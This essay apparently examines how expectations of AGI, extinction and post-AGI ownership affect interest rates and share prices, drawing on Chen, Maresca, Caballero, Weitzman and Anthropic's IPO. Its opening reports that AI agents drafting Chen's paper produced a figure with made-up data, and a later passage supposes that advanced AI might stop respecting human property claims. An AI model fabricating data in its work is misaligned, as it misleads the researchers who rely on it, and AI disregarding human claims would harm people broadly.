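AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen wrote the preface and most of an appendix, and gave the agents a page-and-a-half outline. In each round, one agent planned improvements, another made them, and others ran 25 tests on the result. All of them used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Chen picked the best of five drafts, ran 36 more rounds and corrected a few errors by hand. Early versions contained a figure with made-up data, which the testing agents caught.

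Chen names several remaining errors. The agents failed to cite relevant work, including Andrews and Farboodi's. They also set consumption to zero after extinction, though leaving it undefined would be cleaner. In the standard formula, a dollar is infinitely valuable to someone who consumes nothing, which makes no sense for someone who is dead. This does not affect the share prices, because shares in the model pay nothing after extinction.

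A more serious error is in Proposition 3, which concerns whether the household would block AI if it could. Here a singularity may be good or bad for the household, and the good kind is more likely. In the paper's example, γ is 10, 70% of the singularities that people survive are good, and blocking AI reduces the household's consumption by 1% forever. The household still blocks AI because it can't insure against the bad kind. If it could buy the private shares, it would let AI go ahead. So some of the support for slowing AI down might come from people who would accept the risk if they could insure against it.

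Chen says that the proposition is wrong as written and holds only if there is no risk of extinction. The paper sets the utility of extinction to zero. But when γ is above 1, the standard formula gives every level of consumption a negative utility, so the household prefers extinction to survival at any level of consumption. Andrews and Farboodi could safely set utility after the end to zero because nothing an investor buys in their model changes the chance of an end. Chen's household decides whether to allow the technology that might kill it, so its choice depends on how bad extinction is.

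### A race to own capital

Fear of displacement makes the household in Chen's model want to save, which lowers interest rates. A 1% yearly chance of a singularity, with no extinction, cuts the safe rate from nearly 13% to about 10%. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes a similar fear but finds that interest rates rise.

In this model, AI takes over every job on the day it arrives, and the wages go to whoever controls it. The households that own the most capital at that moment get the most AI workers. Each household's share of AI labour is proportional to

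(its capital ÷ average capital)^s

where s measures how much wealth matters. If s is 0, everyone gets the same number of AI workers and nobody gains by being rich. If s is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI workers, and a larger s favours the rich more strongly.

Capital therefore earns its owner ordinary rent and a larger share of AI wages if AI arrives. Suppose a household owns $100 of capital, which earns 2% in rent. There is a 2% chance that AI arrives next year, in which case an average household's AI workers would earn wages worth $400 to it today. With s at 1, another dollar of capital raises the household's share by 1%, or $4 of wages. A 2% chance of $4 is worth 8 cents, so with 2 cents of rent the extra dollar earns 10 cents in all. Bonds don't increase the household's share of AI wages, so nobody will lend at less than 10%.

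Maresca takes the probable date of AI's arrival from two sources, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the prediction website Metaculus. Metaculus puts more weight on the next few years than Cotra does. Productivity grows by 1.8% a year before AI and by 30% a year afterwards, and γ is 1. The table shows interest rates in the first year after households adopt these beliefs.

| Importance of wealth (s) | 1-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | 1-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
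|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

The row where s is 0 shows the case Chow and colleagues studied, without extinction. Expected growth alone raises the 30-year rate but hardly affects the 1-year rate. The race raises both rates, and most of the effect appears as soon as wealth matters at all.

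All households are alike and save equally, so each ends up with an average share of AI labour, having consumed less along the way. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, since they would all be better off if they could agree to save less. The extra capital also drives down the rent it earns, while interest rates stay high.

The model's numbers are hard to believe because households initially save about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. The result also depends on the assumption that bonds don't count in the race. If AI companies sold their services or shares to anyone with money, a bond would be as useful in the race as a factory, since its owner could sell it when AI arrived and use the money to buy either. Lenders would then have no reason to demand the extra interest, unless the bond took years to mature and its price fell sharply when AI arrived, or the most valuable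 AI companies refused new investors.

### Savers who cannot buy shares

Maresca's 2026 paper reaches the opposite result. According to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, the safe interest rate falls to near zero despite growth of 11% a year, and the equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets, exceeds 20%.

The 2025 and 2026 models differ mainly in who can own capital. In the 2025 model, everyone can, so a household that fears losing its wages buys some. In the 2026 model, some people live on their wages and cannot buy risky investments. The Blockworks newsletter *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca as writing that these workers save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power." Because they can save only in safe assets, their demand pushes the safe rate down. Maresca does not think the new paper refutes the old one, and describes the two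 as the ends of the range of theoretical possibilities.

The earlier example of an AI boom shows why access matters. The chance of a boom is 10%, and a share pays $400 in a boom and $100 otherwise. A bond pays $100 either way, and γ is 2. Suppose that in a boom, owners of capital consume twice as much and workers consume a quarter less.

| Who sets the price | Price of the bond | Return on the bond | Price of the share | Average return on the share |
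|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | $92.50 | 8% | $100 | 30% |
| Workers | $107.78 | −7% | $161.11 | −19% |

If owners set the prices of both the bond and the share, the safe rate is high, as Chow and colleagues expected. If workers set both prices, the share is so valuable as insurance that it returns less than the bond, as in Chen's model. If workers can buy only bonds, they set the bond's price and owners set the share's. The bond then returns −7% and the share 30%. Maresca's 2026 model is far more detailed but produces the same pattern.

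The last case holds only if something limits how much owners borrow, such as lenders' demands for collateral or owners' fear of being in debt if the boom doesn't come. Otherwise, owners would borrow from workers at −7% to buy more shares, which would raise both bond returns and share prices.

The case for AI shares as insurance therefore requires that many people stand to lose from AI and that they have enough money in the share market to affect prices. Rich households own most shares, and many of them would gain from a boom in profits. A worker with no savings may need the insurance more than anyone but cannot buy it. A worker who can buy a few shares benefits, because the insurance is cheap when owners set its price.

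### Owners who save their gains

Interest rates can also fall because the winners save. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, divides people into workers, who spend all their wages, and owners, who like being wealthy for its own sake. The richer the owners are, the larger the part of their income they save, and the lower the return they will accept. In the long run, the interest rate in the model is

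r = ρ ÷ (1 + θW)

where ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ (theta) measures how much they enjoy having it. If ρ is 6%, the rate is 3% when θW is 1 and 2% when θW is 2.

AI adds to this because it does workers' tasks but belongs to owners. Owners' income rises and they save more, which lowers the interest rate and lets the economy support more data centres and other capital. There can then be two stable outcomes, one with little capital, no AI and a high interest rate, and another with plenty of capital, widespread AI and a low interest rate.

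If prices are correct, an economy that starts with little capital stays there. To move it to the high-capital state, investors have to believe mistakenly for a while that AI capital earns more than it does, which raises share prices and investment. The interest rate also rises during the boom because owners have to postpone consumption to fund the investment. As results disappoint, investors gradually correct their belief and prices fall. If they have built enough capital by then, the economy stays in the high-capital state without their optimism. Otherwise, it returns to where it began.

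Caballero finds that the optimism must be large enough and last long enough. Suppose investors at first expect an extra return of 4% a year, but expect only 2% after five years and 1% after fifteen. If the boom needs them to expect at least 2% until companies begin to use AI widely, companies have five years to reach that point. After that, each new data centre reduces the optimism needed for the boom to continue.

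In Caballero's earlier version, from May 2026, investors made no mistake. High prices could be correct as long as everyone expected them to last, because the investment they financed would justify them. A loss of confidence could also justify itself by stopping that investment. Both versions show only what could happen, and neither estimates how likely it is.

AI shares are poor insurance for workers in this model. Wages are higher in the high-capital state than in the low-capital one because companies also build more of the ordinary equipment that people work with, although workers receive a smaller share of total income. Workers do worse if the boom fails and the economy returns to its old state, but AI shares would crash at the same time. The owners lose money on the shares even if the boom succeeds, because they bought at prices that could not last.

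## Fast growth and prices with no finite value

A share has no finite price if its discounted dividends add up to infinity, as in the earlier example with 7% growth. Whether faster growth makes this more likely depends on γ.

### Why faster growth can lower share prices

With no danger of an end, the safe interest rate r is ρ + γg. A share whose dividends grow as fast as consumption sells for 1 ÷ (r − g) times its dividend. Combining the two gives

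price-dividend ratio = 1 ÷ (ρ + (γ − 1)g)

Growth makes future dividends larger, but it also makes people richer, so each dollar of those dividends is worth less to them. If dividends and consumption both grow tenfold, then with γ at 2 each dollar is worth a hundredth as much to people, and the whole dividend is worth a tenth of today's. With γ at 1, the two effects cancel. With γ at 0.5, each dollar is worth about a third as much, and the dividend is worth about three times today's.

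The table shows the price-dividend ratio when impatience is 2% a year.

| γ | 2% growth forever | 4% forever | 20% forever | 20% for ten years, then 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | infinite | infinite | 238 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 16.7 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

Economists disagree about whether AI could make the economy grow by 20% a year. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews models in which the answer depends on how easily AI can replace people and on bottlenecks, the slow tasks that hold back everything else. With γ at 2, even a ten-year boom lowers the ratio almost as much as a permanent one.

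In February 2018 American share prices fell although the economy looked strong. In *Stock Gyrations*, Cochrane (2018) argued that good news about growth could lower prices by raising real interest rates. Shares were then selling for about 40 times their dividends, which implies a gap of 2.5 percentage points between the return investors required and the growth they expected. If the gap widened by half a point, the ratio would fall to 33. Long-term real rates fell from about 7% in 1980 to about zero in 2008, while shares became more expensive relative to dividends. That fits the theory, but Cochrane acknowledged that growth expectations and the extra return investors required for taking risk had also changed.

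The direction of the effect depends on whether γ is above 1. Cochrane puts γ between about 1/2 and 2, and thinks a value above 1 is more likely in this case. The economist Martin Weitzman wrote in *A Unified Bayesian Theory of Equity "Puzzles"* (2005) that economists broadly accept values from about 1 to 3.

γ measures both dislike of risk and dislike of consuming much more at one time than at another. The growth formula contains no risk, so only the second matters here. More general formulas use a separate number for each, since a person might hate gambling but be willing to wait. How much insurance people buy is evidence about their dislike of risk, so it can't settle whether growth raises share prices.

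Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give this ambiguity as one reason not to forecast AI from share prices. They describe it using the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people postpone consumption when interest rates rise and equals 1/γ in the standard formula. Faster growth lowers share prices when this elasticity is below one, but they mistakenly say above one.

One reader replied that it makes more sense to compare chipmakers with other companies, noting that Nvidia's shares had risen by about 161% in less than a year. The formula supports this comparison. If growth rises from 2% to 20% and γ is 2, an ordinary share loses 82% of its value. A chipmaker's share would keep its old price if its dividend immediately rose to 5.5 times its old level and then grew with the economy. Its price relative to ordinary shares would then be 5.5 times as high as before.

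### Growth that never ends

With γ at 0.5 and growth of 4%, every future year adds the same amount to a share's price, so the sum over endless years is infinite. The amounts are equal because dividends grow 4% a year, while impatience and the falling value of a dollar each take off 2% a year.

Only an investor who cared about the very distant future would pay such a price. One who ignored everything more than 200 years away would pay only 200 times the dividend, and one who looked ahead 1,000 years would pay 1,000 times. A thousand years of 4% growth would multiply consumption about a hundred million billion times, which is hard to believe even for someone who expects a great deal from AI.

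The chance that the economy will end makes an infinite price less likely. The formula adds the hazard rate, λ, to impatience, so with λ at 4% a year and γ at 0.5, the price stays finite until growth reaches 12%. Investors who fear extinction or expect unlimited plenty may therefore be able to agree on a price that would not exist if they expected the economy to last forever.

A single company's dividends can outgrow the interest rate even when γ is above 1, but not for long. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year and an AI company's dividends by 30%. If the dividends start at 1% of total consumption, they will exceed total consumption after 19 years. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) treats a technology boom as a temporary rise in dividend growth, with a limit on its size. At an interest rate of 6%, a share whose dividends grow by 30% a year for ten years and 2%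 a year afterwards has a very high but finite price, about 220 times next year's dividend.

### Chen's condition for AI shares

The same problem arises in *Hedging the Singularity*, where a household buys AI shares as insurance against losing from AI. The price-dividend ratio is A ÷ (1 − A), where A is the value today of next year's dividend, allowing for its growth and for the weight on a dollar, divided by this year's dividend. Chen's existence condition requires A to be below 1. If A is 1 or more, each later year adds at least as much to the price as the year before, so the price has no finite value.

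With Chen's baseline numbers and no danger of extinction, the formula for AI shares is

A = 0.9046 × (1 + 9.11π)

where π is the yearly chance of a singularity. The 9.11 comes from multiplying the weight of 3.16 on a dollar after a singularity by the 3.2-fold rise in AI dividends, and then subtracting 1 for the ordinary year that the singularity replaces. At a 1% chance, A is 0.987, which gives the ratio of 76 mentioned earlier. A reaches 1 when the chance is about 1.16%, and above that the formula gives no finite price.

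This simple formula overstates how far later singularities can raise AI dividends, so the paper's figures differ from it. We can calculate the exact ratio by pricing a claim on all dividends and subtracting the value of other companies' dividends. The formula is exact for both values because every singularity multiplies all dividends by 1.5 and other companies' dividends by 1.2.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, simple formula | AI shares, exact |
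|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| 1.0% | 76 | 26.5 |
| 1.1% | 213 | 30 |
| 1.2% | infinite | 34 |
| 2.0% | infinite | 113 |
| 3.0% | infinite | infinite |

The limit of 1.16% therefore comes from the shortcut. In the exact calculation, the price of AI shares stays finite until the chance of a singularity reaches about 2.8%, when the value of a claim on all dividends also becomes infinite. If a fifth of singularities caused extinction, the limit would rise to about 3.8%.

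The paper also considers a singularity that multiplies total consumption by ten but cuts the household's share to a twentieth of what it was, so the household consumes half as much as before. Even if the yearly chance of a singularity is 0.5% and extinction follows in 5% of cases, AI shares have no finite price. The paper attributes this to the household valuing a dollar 160,000 times as highly after the singularity, but that figure leaves out the growth in total consumption. With γ at 4, a household that consumes half as much values a dollar 16 times as highly.

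That is still enough to make A greater than 1, but only because such singularities can happen repeatedly. If only one could happen, AI shares would sell for about 163 times their dividends. Taxing the AI owners would also restore a finite price. Under the simple formula, if a 10% tax were paid to the household, with 5% of it wasted, the household would end up 81% richer instead of half as rich, so the price would fall to about 10 times dividends.

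The model ignores what the household would gain by owning the shares, which explains an infinite price better than Chen's interpretation that the shares are infinitely valuable as insurance. In the baseline case, the household consumes less than 0.07% of the total after ten singularities. If it owned 0.1% of all shares, its dividends alone would exceed that. It would then need money much less than the model assumes, and would stop buying at a finite price.

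### Growth that investors cannot predict

The sum can also be infinite because investors are unsure about growth. When γ is above 1, a possible decline can cause this, because a dollar becomes more valuable as people get poorer. Suppose γ is 2 and impatience, ρ, is 2%. Investors give a 99% chance to growth of 2% a year forever and a 1% chance to a permanent decline. If the decline is 1% a year, a share in the whole economy is worth about 26 times its dividend. The ratio rises to 35 for a decline of 1.9% a year and 125 for 1.99%. At 2% it is infinite, even though investors still give the decline only a 1% chance.

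John Geweke showed in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) that whether expected utility exists can depend on small changes in the assumed probabilities or in what people believed before seeing the data. CRRA, or constant relative risk aversion, is the standard formula with a fixed γ. Weitzman reached similar results independently and used them to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets.

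Over about a century, American shares returned roughly 7% a year after inflation, and safe short-term bills about 1%. With γ at 2, the standard model predicts a gap of only 0.08 percentage points, because consumption has grown so steadily. Weitzman argued that this calculation assumes investors know exactly how much growth varies. But they have to estimate it from limited data, so they can't rule out that the economy is much more volatile than it has looked.

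If growth follows a bell curve with a known spread, extreme crashes are so unlikely that the bond price is finite. If investors have to estimate the spread, their beliefs follow a Student's t distribution, a similar curve with fatter tails. As crashes get more severe, their probability then falls more slowly than the value of a dollar in them rises, so the bond price has no finite value. Weitzman (2007) concluded in *Subjective Expectations and Asset-Return Puzzles* that more data never removes this effect entirely.

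The next table uses made-up probabilities to show how a fat tail affects the price of a bond that pays $1 whatever happens. Here γ is 2. Each row shows how much one size of crash adds to the bond's price.

| Consumption falls to | Weight on a dollar | Added with a thin tail | Added with a fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 0.1 cents | 10 cents |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 0.01 cents | $1 |
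| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 0.001 cents | $10 |

Both columns start with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tenfold fall, and each further tenfold fall makes a dollar a hundred times as valuable. With the thin tail, each further fall is a thousand times less likely than the last, so the amounts quickly shrink. With the fat tail, each is only ten times less likely, so the amounts grow without limit.

Weitzman made the result finite by setting an upper limit on how volatile the economy could be. He proved that the limit can be chosen to produce any positive gap between the returns on shares and safe assets, so matching the historical gap is a weak test. He also found that the limit that matches this gap roughly reproduces the safe interest rate and the volatility of shares, which is stronger support. He wrote that an explosion to infinite prices "does not happen in the real world."

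### Cutting off the tail

In 2009 Weitzman applied the argument to climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He guessed there was about a 5% chance of eventual warming of more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. His "dismal theorem" concerns how much people today should give up to have one more unit of consumption for certain in the future. If the chance of disaster has a fat tail and nothing limits how bad the disaster can be, that amount is infinite.

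Weitzman set a lower limit on consumption, below which people die. He derived it from the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much people would give up to avoid a small risk of death. If that value is 100 times a person's yearly consumption and γ is 2, the limit is about 1% of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the limit is about 0.1%.

Critics have tried to remove the infinity. Nordhaus (2010) argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. Bakshi and Skoulakis (2010) built a version of Weitzman's asset-pricing model that uses more realistic beliefs about volatility and guarantees finite prices. Others pointed out that physical limits may prevent extreme warming by any given date. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replied that a limited rise in temperature could still reduce consumption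 to zero. Many of the models he criticised allow some consumption even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood.

Millner preferred to change the utility function. In the standard formula, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, whatever γ is. We can prevent this by adding a small constant to consumption before calculating its marginal utility. In Millner's example with fat tails, raising this constant from 0.001 to 1 reduces the value of a guaranteed future dollar by a factor of about 100 million. Above 1, the choice of constant matters much less.

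Weitzman had already answered that such changes replace infinity with a large number that depends on an arbitrary choice. The fat-tailed column above illustrates this. Crashes add 11 cents to the price of the bond if we leave out every fall to less than 1% of today's consumption, and $1.11 if we leave out only falls to less than 0.1%. Lowering the limit tenfold raises the added amount about tenfold, and nobody knows exactly where the limit should be.

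But the limit can matter less, even with a fat tail. Suppose investors' beliefs about next year's growth follow Student's t, as they might after about ten years of data, with an average of 2% and a typical variation of 2 percentage points. With γ at 2, the price of a one-year bond is again infinite. If we leave out crashes that reduce consumption to less than a trillionth of today's level, the remaining falls of more than half add only about a hundredth of a cent to the price. The price would rise noticeably only if we included crashes that left someone who now spends $50,000 a year with less than a ten-thousandth of a cent to live on.

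Nobody could survive on consumption that low, so these outcomes amount to extinction, and a dollar should have zero weight in them, as it does in Andrews and Farboodi's model. This removes the infinity, and the minimum needed for survival doesn't have to be precise, because the answer is nearly the same whether it is a tenth of today's consumption or a millionth.

The bond would also have to pay out in the catastrophe. Crooked Timber's *Marty Weitzman on the equity premium* (2004) noted that people who had tried to explain share returns by the risk of catastrophe had trouble describing one in which shares collapsed but bonds stayed safe. Hyperinflation, revolution and nuclear war would all threaten bonds too. A government cannot keep a promise of $1 to each person if there is less than $1 per person to consume.

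The St. Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli proposed in 1713, has a similar problem. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the average payoff, so the average is infinite. Shapley (1972), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, argued that no rational person would pay a large sum to play because they would not believe the promised payoff. If the casino has $1 trillion, the average payoff is only about $41.

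### What a buyer with a budget pays

Even if a small payment were infinitely valuable, nobody could spend an infinite amount on it. Suppose someone has $100 now and expects another $100 next year, but has a 1% chance of receiving nothing. The person can store money safely, earns no interest and is not impatient. With γ at 2, the first cent saved is infinitely valuable by the formula, because without it the person might have nothing at all next year. Each further dollar saved is less valuable, and the best plan is to save only about $13, the point at which another dollar next year is worth exactly one dollar today.

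Millner discusses this distinction between the value of the first small amount and the total someone would pay. He does not think it refutes Weitzman's argument about climate policy, because no policy can carry consumption safely into every possible future. If spending more leaves the same fat tail of disasters, the total someone would pay may be limited only by what they own. The lack of a safe way to carry consumption forward affects asset prices differently, because an asset that pays nothing in the worst disasters gets no value from them, however useful a dollar would be then.

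An infinite price can also undermine the reasoning that led to it. The price of a claim on everything people will ever consume, measured in utility, is the sum of β^t × C^(1−γ) over all future years t. Unless γ is 1, people's expected utility from that consumption is the same sum divided by 1 − γ. If the price is infinite, expected utility is therefore infinite when γ is below 1 and negative infinity when γ is above 1.

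Cochrane's pricing equation starts with an investor who compares expected utility with and without buying slightly more of an asset. If both totals are infinite, the investor cannot tell which choice is better, so there is no reason to expect trading to bring the price to the level in the equation. People could still trade at a finite price, because buyers have limited money and sellers will accept some finite offer.

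## Whether shares would still pay after AGI

A share's price can go to infinity only if the share keeps paying and people keep wanting the money. The LessWrong commenter assumed that AGI would end the economy in which shares have value. AGI might do that, but it might also cause owners to lose their shares, enrich the owners of other companies, or make today's shareholders very rich.

### Five outcomes

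| What happens after AGI | Is a dollar still useful? | Do today's AI shares pay their owners? | Is it an end date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | No | No | Yes |
| Plenty makes money useless | No | Perhaps, but nobody cares | Yes |
| Governments seize the shares or tax away most of the profits | Yes | Little or nothing | No |
| Companies that nobody has founded yet take the profits | Yes | Little | No |
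| Today's AI companies keep the profits | Yes | Yes | No |

In Cochrane's equation, p = E(m x), a share's price p is the expected value of its payoff x multiplied by m, the weight investors give to an extra dollar. If humans go extinct or money becomes useless, m is zero. Seizure and competition from new companies reduce x, but m stays above zero.

Suppose a bond and an AI share each cost $50 today and are due to pay $100 in ten years. If investors see a 30% chance that everyone will die first, both prices fall to $35, and an investor gains nothing by swapping one for the other. If they instead see a 30% chance that the government will seize the company, the share falls to $35 but the bond stays at $50. An investor who foresaw the seizure could have sold the share, bought the bond and enjoyed the profit. The EA Forum argument that well-informed traders have nothing to gain from being right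 therefore doesn't apply to seizure, or to competition from new companies.

### Whether money would become useless

Prices exist because several people want the same thing and cannot all have it. AI could make food, medicine and software almost free, but it couldn't make more beaches in Malibu or more hours in a particular person's day. Energy and raw materials would also be limited. If many people or companies still traded with each other, they would need prices to settle who got what. A single AI that planned the whole economy might do without prices, but predicting that is much more specific than predicting great wealth.

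Scarcity guarantees that a dollar has some value, but money could still matter little to its owner. In the earlier example, the investor who expected to be 50 times richer valued a dollar after AGI at 1/2,500 of its present worth, although shops would still have accepted it.

The value of money from shares after AGI depends on what the owner wants. An owner who wants comfort will soon have enough, but one who wants to outbid other people for scarce things, or to give money away, may never have enough. Anthropic's seven co-founders plan to donate 80% of their equity, which would be worth $112 billion at the price of the company's first public share sale, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). If some diseases still needed cures after AGI, that money could do nearly as much good then as now.

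### The case that capital would matter more

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit unless a war or a wasteful heir interrupts it, because rich people save more than others and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that he was probably wrong about the past but right about the future. Until now, production has needed both capital and labour. If a factory owner buys more hammers than the workers can swing, the extra hammers are worth little and the workers can ask for higher pay. An owner who can also buy robots to swing the hammers no longer faces this limit, and the workers lose their bargaining power. Patel said the likely result is that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors will control all the galaxies.

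Money might also buy more than it does now. Today a billionaire can't simply buy a great research team, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often care more about their work than their pay. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX and gave it more money for most of its history, but SpaceX is far ahead. Once an AI can do the work of the best engineer, anyone who can pay for the computing power can run a thousand copies of it.

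All this is good news for capital as a whole, but an investor can't tell from it which shares to buy. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that the debate mixes up several questions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and how much returns differ between investments. Suppose a data centre earns 30% of its cost every year. It earns three times its cost if it lasts ten years, but only 90% if better chips make it obsolete after three. In the second case its owner loses money, even in an economy where machines do all the work.

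Competition could have the same effect. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the interest-rate argument, thinks rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave AI developers "kind of like Uber and Lyft," which earn money but far less than Google or Apple. Chipmakers face a different danger, because an AGI that could design chips better than Nvidia's engineers would take away Nvidia's main advantage. The companies that own chip factories might gain, however.

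Even an investor who is certain that the owners of capital will end up with all the wealth could pick a company that becomes worthless. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says the company's core business plan is for AI to improve itself. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot achieve this.

### The case that ownership would not protect anyone

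A share has value only if courts and governments enforce the owner's rights. In a democracy, people who lost their wages to AI could still vote to tax its owners. Albrecht quotes Trammell and Patel as calling a global progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme." If governments adopted such a tax, AI companies could earn enormous profits and still pay their shareholders little.

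People who expect ownership to last reply that countries rarely choose this kind of levelling. The historian Walter Scheidel concluded in *The Great Leveler* that total war, violent revolution, pandemics and state collapse have caused every large reduction in inequality. A tax on capital would also need many countries to cooperate, since owners could otherwise move their companies to whichever country taxed least. While countries are competing to build AI, each also has a reason to keep investors happy.

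Two of these replies may not hold for long. AGI could itself cause a war or a revolution. The competition for investors' money would end if AI systems could build their own data centres, since a government that controlled the systems would no longer need to raise money.

Some people who expect capital to matter more also fear that states will stop caring about their citizens once AI does the work and fights the wars. But such a state could also ignore shareholders, because they have already handed over their money. The law might still protect shareholders out of habit, or because the people in power owned shares themselves, but someone with $5,000 in an index fund couldn't count on either.

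A government might not need to take a company's ordinary shares to control it. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that the American constitution allows the government to take private property, including shares, as long as it pays "just compensation." If a company has 100 million ordinary shares at $2 each, the government could buy control for $102 million by taking 51% of them. Control of Anthropic might be much cheaper relative to the company's size, because it rests with two special shares that have no claim on the profits. A trust holds one, which appoints a majority of the board, and a company belonging to the founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes.

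If the government seized only those two shares, ordinary shareholders would keep theirs, but they would own part of a company the government might run for military purposes. Porcaro thinks they could have a surprisingly weak case for compensation, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its stated purpose ahead of profit. Judges might reject such an unusual seizure, though, and Porcaro doubts one will happen soon.

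All of this assumes that people are still in charge. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them false or even absurd. An investor's heirs could own galaxies only if AI systems far more capable than they are kept respecting their ownership. The systems might, because they would need property rights to trade with each other. But they could respect each other's property and not ours, as European settlers in America respected one another's land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there.

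An investor who fears a tax on AI companies can buy government bonds, but bonds won't protect an investor who fears that AI will ignore all human claims. The only safe course then is to spend the money beforehand. This is almost the same position as expecting extinction, except that there would be survivors who badly needed the money. Fear of losing control should therefore push down the prices of shares and bonds together, much as fear of extinction does.

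### What AI companies have told investors

OpenAI once raised money through a subsidiary called OpenAI Global, LLC. In the subsidiary's operating agreement, OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world." It also said that the subsidiary might never make a profit and was free to reinvest whatever it earned. OpenAI capped investors' returns as well, so even if money kept its value, they could have received only part of the gains from AGI.

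The notice comes close to the LessWrong commenter's view, but OpenAI wrote that money's role was hard to know, not that it would have none. Investors who read the notice and still put in billions must have hoped either that their claims would keep some value or that they could profit before AGI. OpenAI has since reorganised, and its *Our structure* explains that a nonprofit foundation now appoints every member of the company's board. An ordinary shareholder would therefore have little influence over what the company did with its profits after AGI.

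Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that 93 of the 335 pages describe risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's prospectus. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's.

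In its S-1, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It also warned that AI could concentrate power and wealth, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes these passages and notes that chief executive Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

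Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders can sue over risks they failed to disclose. The length of Anthropic's list is therefore poor evidence of what the company believes. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understated the danger, since it mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound like a normal business.

Amodei's estimate is more useful for pricing the shares. A 25% chance of extinction before a payment is due lowers the payment's value by a quarter, or by more if extinction is most likely in the scenarios where the company would otherwise have earned the most. A buyer who accepted his highest estimate could still pay a great deal for the shares.

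### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company offered 980 million shares at $83, for about $81 billion. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued Anthropic at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion. The price fell 13% in one afternoon, and it is hard to believe that anyone's view of AGI changed that much in that time.

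On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks running the sale had bought another 147 million shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion, only about 6% of the company. Two days earlier, Anthropic (2026) had listed about 24 million shares for sale by existing shareholders, roughly 0.1% of the company. If people who expect AGI wanted to get rid of AI shares, Anthropic's founders, staff and early investors should have been eager to sell. The small number offered is weak evidence against the commenter, though, because banks usually stop insiders from selling much until months after a listing.

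Anthropic's listing lets ordinary savers insure themselves against financial losses from AI. In Chen's model, the household could not buy shares in the private AI companies that would make it relatively poorer. Now a worker who fears losing wages to Claude can own part of the company that makes it. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

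Philip Trammell argues in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality* that private ownership of the returns from AI is already concentrating wealth. Many savers could not buy shares in Anthropic until November. Investors in its private funding round had already valued the company at $965 billion in May, so much of the gain had gone to people who could buy earlier.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, people who think they are worthless can borrow and sell them, although there may not be many to borrow because so few are in public hands. Short selling was difficult while the company was private, so its price came from investors who liked it enough to buy. If Anthropic joins a major index, funds that copy the index will have to buy its shares whatever their managers think of AGI.

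Halperin said in September that share prices were a poor guide to AGI, partly because the two leading developers were private. With a public price, anyone can now compare a leading developer's shares with those of its suppliers and customers every day. The comparison may show which companies investors expect to profit while shares still have value, but it won't show whether they expect an end that would make every share worthless.

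### Profits before the end

A company can be worth a lot today even if it does not survive AGI, as long as it earns enough beforehand. The table shows how much the years before AGI could contribute to a company's value today if it paid out the same amount every year. It uses a discount rate of 10% and assumes that shareholders get nothing afterwards.

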